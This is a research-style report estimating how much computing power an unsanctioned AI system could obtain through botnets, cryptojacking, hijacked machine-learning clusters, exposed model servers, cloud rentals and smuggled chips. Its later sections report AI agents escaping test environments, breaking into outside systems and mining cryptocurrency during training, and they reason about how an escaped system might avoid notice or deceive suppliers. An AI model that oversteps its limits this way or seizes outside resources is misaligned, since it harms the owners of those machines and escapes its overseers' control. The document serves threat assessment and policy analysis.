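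Even an accurate count of infected machines exceeds the number online at once. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* (2025) describes how XLab took over one of the botnet's control addresses and logged the devices that connected to it. On three consecutive days in December 2025, devices connected from 1.36, 1.83 and 1.5 million addresses, but the three days together produced 2.7 million different addresses. The daily counts were lower because the infected devices were TV boxes in many time zones, and people switch them off at night.

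XLab concluded that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices, because it could see only part of the botnet. On the busiest day, someone had disabled other control servers, which drove more devices to the control address XLab was watching. That day's count is therefore a reasonable minimum, though some devices may have changed IP address during the day and been counted more than once.

According to a 2010 post on the network operators' mailing list NANOG, the media and antivirus companies usually report a botnet's footprint, meaning every machine it has infected, because that number is more impressive than the number online. The footprint can be many times larger. The spam botnet Mega-D had 48,785 active machines on its busiest day, according to eWeek.

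### What millions of TV boxes could compute

A cheap TV box has a processor like an inexpensive phone's and can perform perhaps 50 billion operations per second. Two million of these boxes would nominally equal about 100 H100e. Each box has only 1 to 4 GB of memory, some of it used by the operating system, so it could run only very small language models, and cameras and routers could not run even those.

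Their internet connections are worth much more to criminals. XLab estimates that Kimwolf could send nearly 30 terabits per second. That total was large enough to set records for DDoS attacks. Divided among 1.8 million devices, it is about 17 megabits per second each. An ordinary home connection can supply that, but it is far too slow for splitting a large AI model among the devices.

### Tracing mined Monero to malware

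Cryptojackers mostly mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed so that ordinary processors can compete with specialized chips. Monero hides who pays whom, but many mining pools (groups that share rewards, such as Nanopool) publish what they have paid to each account. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) used these payments to measure the amount of Monero that malware had mined.

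"A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem" identified about a million cryptocurrency miners among 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019. It extracted the accounts that received the earnings by inspecting the files and running them in isolation. It then obtained each account's earnings from the main mining pools, and grouped accounts into campaigns when their malware shared features such as a download server.

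Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 2,235 Monero-mining campaigns that had earned about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. The ten largest campaigns had earned 60% of those coins. One of them, which the researchers named Freebuf, had mined more than 163,000.

The true share was probably higher. Some pools publish no payments, including one where almost 5,000 accounts from the malware were registered. The study also left out mining in web browsers. It normally counted a file as malware only if at least ten antivirus programs had flagged it, so it missed malware that few programs recognized. Criminals might also have used the same accounts to mine on their own computers, which would make the estimate too high, but this error is smaller.

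The 4.37% is also an average over Monero's whole history, including its early years, when miners received far more coins per day and malware was less common. Five of the ten largest campaigns began in June 2016 or later and together mined 296,000 coins. Under Monero's issuance schedule, all miners received about 4.8 million coins between June 2016 and April 2019. These five campaigns alone therefore mined about 6% of the new coins.

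### Coinhive and mining in the browser

Coinhive, a service launched in September 2017, let a website mine Monero on its visitors' computers while the page was open. It offered this as an alternative to advertising and kept 30% of the proceeds. Many site owners never asked visitors for permission, and hackers added Coinhive's script to sites they had broken into.

Browser mining reached many people but earned little. Two 2018 studies cited by Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil estimated its income at about 750 and 1,270 coins per month, compared with an average of 13,700 for malware. Miners received roughly 100,000 coins a month in total at the time, so even the higher estimate is a little over 1%. Earning that much would have taken around 200,000 open browsers at any moment if each made 30 guesses per second, and each browser stopped mining when the visitor left the page.

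Coinhive closed in March 2019, saying the business was no longer viable after Monero's price fell and its mining algorithm changed. Later measurements mostly count attempts. The security company SonicWall recorded 1.06 billion cryptojacking attempts in 2023, over seven times as many as the year before. One infected web page can trigger thousands of attempts, and most attempts that a security product records have failed, so this number is a poor measure of how many processors criminals control. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of malware earnings on the same scale.

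### An estimate from Monero's hash rate

Monero's hash rate offers another way to estimate the number of captured processors. In late 2025 it was between 5 and 6 billion hashes per second. A fast desktop processor manages about 10,000 hashes per second and an ordinary one about 5,000. An old machine, or one on which the malware holds back to avoid notice, may manage only 1,000. The calculation is:

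captured processors = network hash rate × malware share ÷ hash rate per processor

The table uses a hash rate of 6 billion and malware shares of 4.4%, the study's figure, and 10%, which allows for what the study missed and for the higher share after 2016.

| Hashes per second, per processor | Processors in the whole network | Captured, at 4.4% | Captured, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600,000 | 26,000 | 60,000 |
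| 5,000 | 1.2 million | 53,000 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 million | 264,000 | 600,000 |

A modern eight-core desktop processor can perform about a trillion 32-bit operations per second, or roughly 0.001 H100e. The captured processors would then equal between 26 and 600 H100e. The upper end is probably too high, because it assumes that even the slowest miners have modern processors. All Monero miners worldwide, lawful or not, would provide perhaps 600 to 6,000 H100e.

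The malware share is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from a period that ended in early 2019. Later that year, Monero switched to an algorithm that favors ordinary processors even more strongly. The change may have helped criminals, who mostly capture ordinary computers, but it also attracted lawful miners with server processors. Some of today's hash rate also comes from purpose-built mining machines, so the network contains fewer ordinary processors than the table implies.

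The captured machines would be more useful for running small models than their rating in H100e implies. Based on the earlier estimates for home machines, a desktop PC with enough free memory could run a 7 GB model at several tokens per second. But control of these PCs is split among many rival groups.

Captured machines in Smominru, an older botnet, also delivered little computing power each. The security company Proofpoint counted 526,000 infected Windows machines in the botnet in January 2018, when it earned about 24 Monero a day, or 0.6% of the coins issued. The whole Monero network then ran at very roughly 800 million hashes per second, so each infected machine contributed about 9 hashes per second on average. A desktop processor of the time could do 100 to 300. Many of the machines must have been off, weak, already cleaned or mining at reduced speed.

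Small botnets earn almost nothing. Security Buzz's *How a Single AI Prompt Built a 90-Host Botnet* describes an attacker who captured 91 machines with malware that an AI model had apparently written, and earned about five pounds. The security company Darktrace discovered the attack through decoy servers. The evidence of AI authorship was good but not conclusive. The code had long explanatory comments, which are rare in malware, and a detection tool gave a 76% probability that an AI had written it.

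Five pounds is little even for a botnet of 91 machines. Monero miners together earn 432 coins a day. At £300 per coin, a processor doing 5,000 hashes per second would earn about 11 pence a day, so 91 of them would have earned five pounds in half a day. The botnet was probably short-lived, or its machines were slow. If each machine was equivalent to 0.001 H100e, all 91 together had less than half the rated speed of one RTX 5090. AI may have made the malware easier to write, but it did not increase what each captured processor could earn.

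### How long captured machines last

Infections can outlast the criminals' interest in them. Defenders took over the addresses that Conficker used for its instructions in 2009, and its creators abandoned it. Six years later nearly a million machines still had the worm, as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.9% per week:

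share still infected after *w* weeks = e^(−0.009 × *w*)

That is a fall of 37% in a year, or half in about 18 months. National programs that helped people clean their computers had no measurable effect, according to The Register (2015). Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of the decline came from people buying new computers or upgrading Windows. About 284,000 of the machines also carried a second botnet's malware, so probably many owners had neglected security in general.

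Police and internet companies usually go after a botnet's control servers, because there are far fewer of them than infected devices and an intruder can't use a machine without controlling it. But the devices often stay infected or vulnerable, and another criminal can take them. When American authorities shut down a botnet called RapperBot in August 2025, they left up to 95,000 devices for rivals to compete over, and Aisuru captured more than a quarter of them, according to Jacobs. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that Aisuru grew from about 50,000 active devices a day to nearly 200,000 within days. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000, so most of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

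Kimwolf was also hard to stop. It reached 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026). The network company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru control servers in about four months, but the operators usually had new ones running within hours. In December, XLab's daily count fell from 1.83 million addresses to about 200,000, but the operators had replaced their control addresses, so XLab may have lost sight of most devices. Estimates published the following month still put the botnet at over 2 million devices.

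Action against the operators and the botnet's method of spreading may have done more. In January 2026, Synthient publicly disclosed the weakness that had let Kimwolf grow, and this slowed its growth somewhat. American, Canadian and German authorities acted against all four botnets in March, and Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)). In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault (2026)) reported another botnet built on Mirai, ten years after the original.

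Mining campaigns follow a similar pattern, in that many are short and a few last for years. About 70% of the smallest campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's data lasted less than a year, but eight of the 15 largest ran for four years or more. Monero changed its algorithm three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and each time miners needed new software. About 72% of campaigns stopped earning after the first change, 89% after the second and 96% after the third. The last figure may be too high, because the data ended only a month after the third change, when some operators may still have been updating their machines. The infected computers often kept mining with outdated software, which earned nothing.

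To keep its captured machines, an unsanctioned AI system would have to maintain them better than most criminals do. It would probably lose AI-capable PCs faster than Kimwolf lost TV boxes, because owners are more likely to notice a slow, noisy computer than a TV box that relays some traffic.

### Did criminals ignore graphics cards or fail to get them?

Most botnet operators had no reason to look for graphics cards. Kimwolf's commands were mainly for relaying traffic for paying customers, who wanted a home connection and did not care which processor the device had. Monero miners also had little need for cards, since their software ran on almost any PC. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 2,449 campaigns with Monero accounts but only 132 with Ethereum accounts.

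The estimate from Monero's hash rate leaves out graphics cards, which would make a large difference for an AI system. A graphics card of average speed provides about 0.04 H100e, as much computing power as forty desktop processors. If only a tenth of the PCs that mine Monero for criminals have such a card, the cards together have four times the computing power of all the processors.

Lack of motive can be only part of the explanation, however. Shortly before Ethereum mining ended in 2022, a mid-range card earned about $1.40 a day, roughly ten times what an ordinary processor earns from Monero in the calculation above, so a criminal who controlled thousands of gaming PCs had good reason to use their cards. If this had happened on a huge scale, many single-card machines should have appeared among Ethereum's miners, because most gaming PCs have only one card. But data from the pool that McDonald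 examined suggest that the whole network had only about half a million such machines, including those of lawful hobbyists.

Captured gaming PCs therefore probably numbered in the hundreds of thousands at most, or under 0.3% of the world's graphics cards. This evidence is indirect, and criminals may have avoided that pool or combined many PCs under one name, making them look like one large machine. Still, it suggests that gaming PCs were harder to capture or keep than TV boxes, even when they were worth money.

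The record supports a wide range for the share of machines that attackers capture. Conficker's 9 to 15 million infections were about 0.9% to 1.5% of the roughly one billion PCs in use in 2009. The 26,000 to 600,000 processors that may be mining Monero for criminals today are between 0.001% and 0.03% of some 2 billion PCs. If attackers captured 1% of the estimated 220 million graphics cards in use, they would have 2.2 million cards, or about 90,000 H100e. At 0.01%, they would have 22,000 cards, or about 900 H100e. These totals include machines that are switched off or have too little memory.

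The higher share may no longer be realistic for human criminals. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems between 1998 and 2005, but better security has made this much harder. The main obstacle is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm spread without users doing anything. WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017, relied on a flaw that the U.S. National Security Agency had discovered and then lost control of. A switch accidentally left in the code stopped the worm after seven hours.

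AI could remove that obstacle. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and successful forecasters when AI models would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers turn such flaws into working attacks within three months. The median answer was 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the forecasters. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but neglected machines may never receive the fixes.

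## How often are machine-learning clusters hijacked, and how large are they?

Attackers have hijacked hundreds of machine-learning clusters since 2023, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. The largest one that researchers have described had more than 1,000 machines, but its total computing power was probably less than 50 H100e. That is tiny compared with a modern AI data center, but it could exceed the low estimate of 26 H100e for all the PCs that mine Monero for criminals.

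A cluster is also more useful for AI than a botnet with the same rated speed, because it often has fast links, software for running models, and graphics cards with at least 40 GB of memory.

Published numbers can make this source look much larger than it is, because most of them count exposed servers, which anyone on the internet can reach. Attackers are known to have taken over far fewer. Neither count measures how many graphics cards the servers contain. The table separates exposed servers from hijacked ones for three programs: Ray, which divides AI work among many machines; ComfyUI, which generates images; and Ollama, which runs open-weight language models.

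| Software | Exposed to the internet | Known to be hacked | Hardware reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, 2023–2024 | 315 hosts in one count, "thousands" of servers in another | hundreds of clusters | some Nvidia A6000 cards |
| Ray, 2024–2025 | over 230,000 servers, including decoys | no total published | A100 cards; one cluster of over 1,000 machines |
| ComfyUI, 2026 | over 1,000 servers | 97 break-ins in one round of scanning | no models or numbers |
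| Ollama, 293-day survey | 175,108 hosts | not counted | only the sizes of the AI models |

### ShadowRay: exposed servers and hacked clusters

Anyscale, which maintains Ray, designed it for closed networks, but some users leave their clusters open to the internet. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been taking over such clusters for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Security researchers consider ShadowRay the first known case of attackers exploiting AI infrastructure to reach the work running on it.

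Oligo reported thousands of hacked servers and hundreds of hacked clusters, which can both be true because a cluster contains several machines. At the end of that month, Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, independently found only 315 exposed Ray hosts worldwide (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). This agrees fairly well with Oligo's numbers if each host was the visible part of a cluster of about ten machines. Censys also counted after Oligo had published its warning, when some owners may already have closed off their clusters.

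A second campaign came to light in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also written for Oligo, reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The size of this increase is doubtful, because the report's own chart shows a tenfold rise, which would put the earlier number at around 20,000. Some of the 230,000 are also honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and observe attackers.

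Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers had hacked some of the exposed servers but don't give a total, so the second campaign may have been larger or smaller than the first. It may have begun in September 2024, and it continued after the attackers lost the online accounts from which they distributed their software. When one hosting service removed their account in early November 2025, they set up a replacement on another service within days. When that service also blocked them, they set up another account within two hours.

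### Hardware in the hacked clusters

Oligo found that most machines in the clusters hacked during the first campaign had graphics processors. The only model it names is the A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, rated at about 0.16 H100e. One card can hold Llama 3 70B at 4 bits per weight. Without the number of cards, we can't reliably estimate the whole campaign's computing power in H100e.

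Oligo estimated that the machines attackers might have taken were worth almost a billion dollars, which is probably far too high. Oligo mentions that a graphics-processor machine on Amazon's cloud can cost as much as $858,480 a year. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,160 machines for a year, and machines with A6000 cards are much cheaper. A billion dollars divided among the 315 hosts that Censys found is about $3 million each, roughly the value of the largest cluster in the second campaign. The hosts exposed in 2024 probably did not all belong to clusters of that size.

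Lumelsky and Elbaz describe this largest cluster in more detail. It had over 1,000 machines, and renting them would have cost between $3 million and $4 million a year. They also report that the attackers preferred clusters with A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. If A100s accounted for the cluster's entire value, the most it could have contained is:

$4,000,000 ÷ ($3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 150 A100s ≈ 48 H100e

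The lower value and the higher rental price give 86 A100s, or about 27 H100e. The true figure may well be lower, because $3 million to $4 million a year spread over 1,000 machines is only 34 to 46 cents per machine per hour, about a tenth of the hourly rental price of one A100. Most of the machines were probably ordinary servers without an A100. If none had a graphics processor, the whole cluster would have been equivalent to about 1 H100e, at the rate used earlier for desktop processors.

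The attackers' software used only about 60% of a cluster's processors, so they would have had less than 30 H100e from this one. An AI system trying to stay unnoticed might have to limit its use similarly.

Even so, a cluster of A100s totalling 30 H100e is valuable. It matches the rated speed of more than 140 RTX 5090 gaming cards, and each A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory. It could run many copies of a 70-billion-weight model, or a few copies of a much larger one, but it could not train a leading model. Even at its full rated 16-bit speed, it would take nearly seven years to do the training run of Llama 3 70B.

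### What the attackers did with the clusters

In both campaigns the attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency. One attacker in the first campaign ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a mining pool, and the attackers in the second ranked first in a smaller pool of just over 100. Several criminal groups broke into the same clusters and shut down one another's mining software, so no single group had all the captured computing power.

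Oligo found that intruders could reach company databases, passwords and AI models, and Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one hacked server with access to 240 GB of source code, models and data. The second group of attackers also used some clusters for DDoS attacks. Neither report describes attackers using the clusters to train or run their own AI models.

Mining earns only a small fraction of what such hardware rents for. An A100 rents for at least $72 a day. On the day Ethereum mining ended, an RTX 3090 was earning $0.65 a day from other coins. An A100 has roughly twice that card's memory bandwidth, so if earnings rose in proportion to bandwidth, it would have made less than $1.50 a day, or about 2% of its rental price. Coin prices have changed since then, but the gap is very large.

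Someone who needed processors for AI would therefore have a much stronger motive to take these clusters than the miners did. The attackers in the ShadowRay campaigns took capacity for a modest return, and a more motivated intruder might take more. But owners are more likely to notice missing capacity when they need the cluster for their own work, and they have good reason to protect hardware that costs millions of dollars a year.

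### Image-generation servers

People often run ComfyUI on rented cloud machines with powerful graphics cards. In March 2026, Censys discovered that someone was systematically breaking into exposed ComfyUI servers. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) counts a little over 1,000 exposed servers, after excluding many honeypots.

The attacker had left their files open to view, so Censys could read the results of the attacker's own scanning. This is unusually good evidence, because it shows how the numbers shrink at each step:

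| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses checked in one round | about 6,400 | |
| Working ComfyUI servers | 624 | 10% |
| Servers that the attacker's software judged vulnerable | 214 | 34% |
| Successful break-ins | 97 | 45% |

The attacker thus broke into up to 16% of the working servers in one round, which took a few hours. The highest recorded capture share for botnets of home PCs was around 1%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 16% is a share only of servers that were already open to the internet. But they suggest that an intruder can capture a high share of a small pool of badly protected machines.

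The log may overstate the attacker's success. Many of the 624 servers were probably honeypots, which the attacker ran into often, and some of the 97 break-ins may have been into honeypots too. Censys also found that some of the servers listed as vulnerable required a login, so either the attacker's software had made mistakes or the owners had since secured them. Scaling up the 97 break-ins to the full target list of 105,210 addresses would be a mistake, because the first 6% of the list already contained more than half as many working servers as Censys could find on the whole internet.

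The hacked servers mined the cryptocurrencies Monero and Conflux, and the attacker could also relay internet traffic through them. Mining income began after March 11 and was growing by the end of the month. Censys does not report which graphics cards the servers had, so their computing power is unknown.

### Exposed AI models

Ollama is a program that runs open-weight models on a person's own computer, and by default only that computer can use them. Some owners make the model reachable from the internet, and strangers can then send it requests at the owner's expense without taking over the machine.

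The security research group SentinelLABS worked with Censys to look for such hosts for 293 days, and its *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Most were not available for long, and about 36% appeared in only one scan. Some of these may have been home computers that were counted more than once because their internet address had changed. A core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

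These hosts stayed online for an average of four to five months, according to Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate*, an article by one of the survey's researchers. That is a little under half of the survey period, so about 9,000 to 12,000 of the 23,000 were probably reachable at any one time. A smaller group of 5,000 hosts was available 87% of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models each.

The survey did not record processors, but the sizes of the models give some idea of what they were. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the models were stored at 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits per weight, a model of this size takes 4 to 7 GB, which fits in the memory of a gaming card, a recent Mac or an ordinary server, so some hosts may not have a graphics card.

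The calculations for home machines allow a rough estimate of output instead. With a 7 GB model, the limit was 13 tokens per second for a desktop PC using its main memory and 96 for an RTX 5070. If each served one user at a time, the 5,000 most reliable hosts could together generate at most 65,000 tokens per second at the slower speed, or 480,000 at the faster one. That would be enough for a great deal of spam or simple automated work, but each host would be running its own small model.

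Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run programs or call other services, so a stranger might be able to use those hosts for more than generating text. However, access lasts only as long as the owner leaves the model reachable.

A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but nobody has the same control over a computer in someone's home. In one classification, large cloud companies and home or telecom networks each accounted for 32% of hosts. Among hosts with a model running at the time of the scan, smaller cloud providers had the largest share, at about a third. The machines most useful to a stranger may therefore be easier to disconnect than the others.

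Attackers have begun to look for these models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a honeypot that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI model. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs searching for exposed models or testing stolen access keys.

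One request contained complete instructions for an AI agent to find new targets, break into them and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators apparently wanted to use someone else's model to do the planning. The honeypot only recorded the instructions, so the request is evidence only of intent. The number of requests also does not show how many real models attackers have used.

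### Advertised AI botnets

*Mycelium Framework* (Morag, July 2026) describes an advertisement on a criminal forum for what would be the first botnet built to sell AI computing. The seller says the software assigns work to hacked machines according to their processors, graphics cards and local models. For example, a machine with a local model might write bulk spam, while one with stolen access to a leading commercial model would get harder tasks.

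The seller supplied no code and no proof that the software had ever run. Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, found no other trace of it and thought many of the claims looked exaggerated. He still considers the design feasible because criminals have already used nearly all of its parts separately. The advertisement is evidence that somebody expects a market for stolen AI computing, but it doesn't document any additional hacked machines.

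### AI agents that used machines without permission

In a few cases, an AI agent has used or broken into machines without a criminal directing it. A team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during its training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training system, which ran the agent in sandboxes meant to isolate it from other systems. The agent diverted processors the team was already using, so it gained no new hardware.

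In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*. Investigators later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, researchers connected further attacks to OpenAI's agents (Deutscher, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, 2026).

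Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured security tests. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The number of agents or systems in these incidents is a poor measure of how much computing power was captured. An agent can send commands to a machine that has no graphics card, while the model behind the agent keeps running on its developer's chips. To run without those chips, the agent would need a copy of the model's weights and a machine or cluster with enough memory to run them.

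## How much computing power can be rented with few questions asked?

An unsanctioned AI system with money could rent a cluster instead of breaking into one, most likely through a person or company acting for it. At the end of 2025, cloud companies had at most about 9 million H100e to rent out, nearly half of the world's stock, but large, known customers had already reserved most of that. A few hundred thousand H100e were probably available to a stranger at short notice. Money is a tighter limit, since $10 million a year pays for only about 460 H100s.

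### The market outside the hyperscalers

Neoclouds, the smaller AI-focused clouds, probably owned most of the roughly 4 million H100e that Epoch AI could not fully assign to owners at the end of 2025. The largest, CoreWeave, had about 850 megawatts of active capacity then. OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e in 1.9 gigawatts, so at the same ratio CoreWeave would have had around 780,000 H100e.

A new customer could rent very little of this capacity. In its 2025 share sale prospectus, CoreWeave reported that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts and that 62% came from Microsoft alone. If 4% of all 4 million H100e were open to short-term customers, they could rent 160,000. Smaller clouds depend less on a few large contracts, so the true share could be 10%, or 400,000 H100e. Both figures may be too high, because some of the unidentified owners don't rent out chips at all. Advertised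 capacity can also include the same chips twice. For example, Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers, according to Epoch AI.

On graphics card marketplaces, private owners and small data centers list their machines, and the site finds renters and takes a commission. Token-paid networks work similarly but pay owners in a cryptocurrency. Some also reward owners for keeping a machine connected, whether or not anyone rents it, which gives people a reason to register weak or even nonexistent machines. In April 2024, one network's count of connected graphics processors reportedly fell from about 600,000 to 10,000 after its operators tightened their checks for fake machines.

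Nobody appears to have audited these platforms. If 100,000 cards were really available and averaged 0.1 H100e each, they would total 10,000 H100e. More owners would probably join if renters paid as much as Ethereum mining did shortly before it ended, about $1.42 an hour for each H100e. But large customers can rent data-center chips, which have far more memory each, for about the same price, so few would pay that much for gaming cards.

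Some hosting companies attract criminals by ignoring complaints about their customers, but they mostly rent out ordinary servers. Dutch police seized 127 servers from one such host in February 2025 and about 250 from another that November. Even if each server provided 0.01 H100e, ten times as much as a desktop processor, 250 of them would provide only 2.5 H100e. Such a host is more useful for controlling hacked machines than for running a large model.

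| Part of the market | Owned or advertised | Open to a new customer |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds and unidentified owners | about 4 million H100e | 160,000–400,000 H100e |
| Card marketplaces and token-paid networks | up to hundreds of thousands of cards | perhaps 10,000 H100e |
| Hosts that ignore complaints | hundreds of servers per police seizure | a few H100e each |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the first entry relies heavily on one company's contracts and the second on an assumed number of cards.

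### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, but for years they could lawfully rent them abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several cases. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals come to about 5,800 and 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

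Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one, which is probably true for the largest models of 2026. But if the chips sustained 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they could repeat Llama 3 70B's training run in about a month.

The total is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million, and subtracting the chips reserved for leading American AI developers leaves 11 million. King then examines the unidentified owners more closely and lowers the figure to about 9 million that customers anywhere could rent.

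The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate, and cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million. The upper bound of 9 million assumes that Chinese companies rent everything on the market. That total may include chips that cloud companies such as Google use for their own products.

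An estimate from the demand side also favors the lower end. Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, estimates that China needs about 2.8 million H100e to train and run its models. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had acquired roughly 1.2 million through legal purchases and domestic production, and perhaps another 660,000 through smugglers. Rentals of 670,000 to 1 million would bring the total to between 2.5 and 2.9 million. This is a weak check, because the figures may not refer to the same date and Corvino describes much of his method as guesswork, but several million rented H100e would be hard to reconcile with his estimate.

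Rentals may have grown since then. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

King's upper bound is 13 times the lower bound, which shows how little outsiders know about who uses rented chips. King knows of no cloud company that shares the figure with the American government. In August 2026 two senators proposed a law that would require a yearly official assessment of China's computing capacity, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

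However, the suppliers presumably know much more. Tencent did not need to hide from the company that rented it 15,000 chips, because the deal was legal. An unsanctioned AI system would have to deceive its supplier or find one that did not care, so the Chinese rentals are poor evidence of how much computing power it could get.

### Smuggled chips

A smuggler's position is closer to that of an unsanctioned system, because smugglers have to deceive suppliers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

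Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e combines simulations based on two methods. The first starts with court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. The analysts discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and gives 700,000.

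The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. A ChinaTalk analyst calculated 452,000 H100e for the same two years. That figure builds on older work that also influenced Epoch AI's second method.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of a server manufacturer of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. In the other, a cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for none of the missing 50,000 having gone to China.

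Buyers can thus obtain very large numbers of chips against the wishes of the manufacturer and the American government. But these buyers had advantages that an unsanctioned AI system would probably lack. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers could look for customers fairly openly. The buyers also had buildings, electricity and staff, while a system without human partners could not take delivery of the chips.

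### What must cloud companies know about their customers?

US rules on customer checks have come mainly from export control, which governs what may leave the country. The responsible agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export and reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

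In January 2024, BIS proposed a much broader rule aimed at cyberattacks. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that American cloud companies would have had to identify the beneficial owner of every account, collect more information about foreign customers, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The American companies would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024) reports that the proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who substantially controls the customer or holds at least 25% of it. An AI system could not qualify, so every account would have needed a person who met this definition. The rule would also have covered free trials.

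BIS apparently never put this proposal into force. It rested on an executive order from the end of President Trump's first term and a later one on AI, which he revoked in January 2025.

BIS finally restricted some rentals in November 2026. The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or about 20 other places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits:

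TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centers that already served customers covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a license. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers' ownership (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the data center refuses to provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

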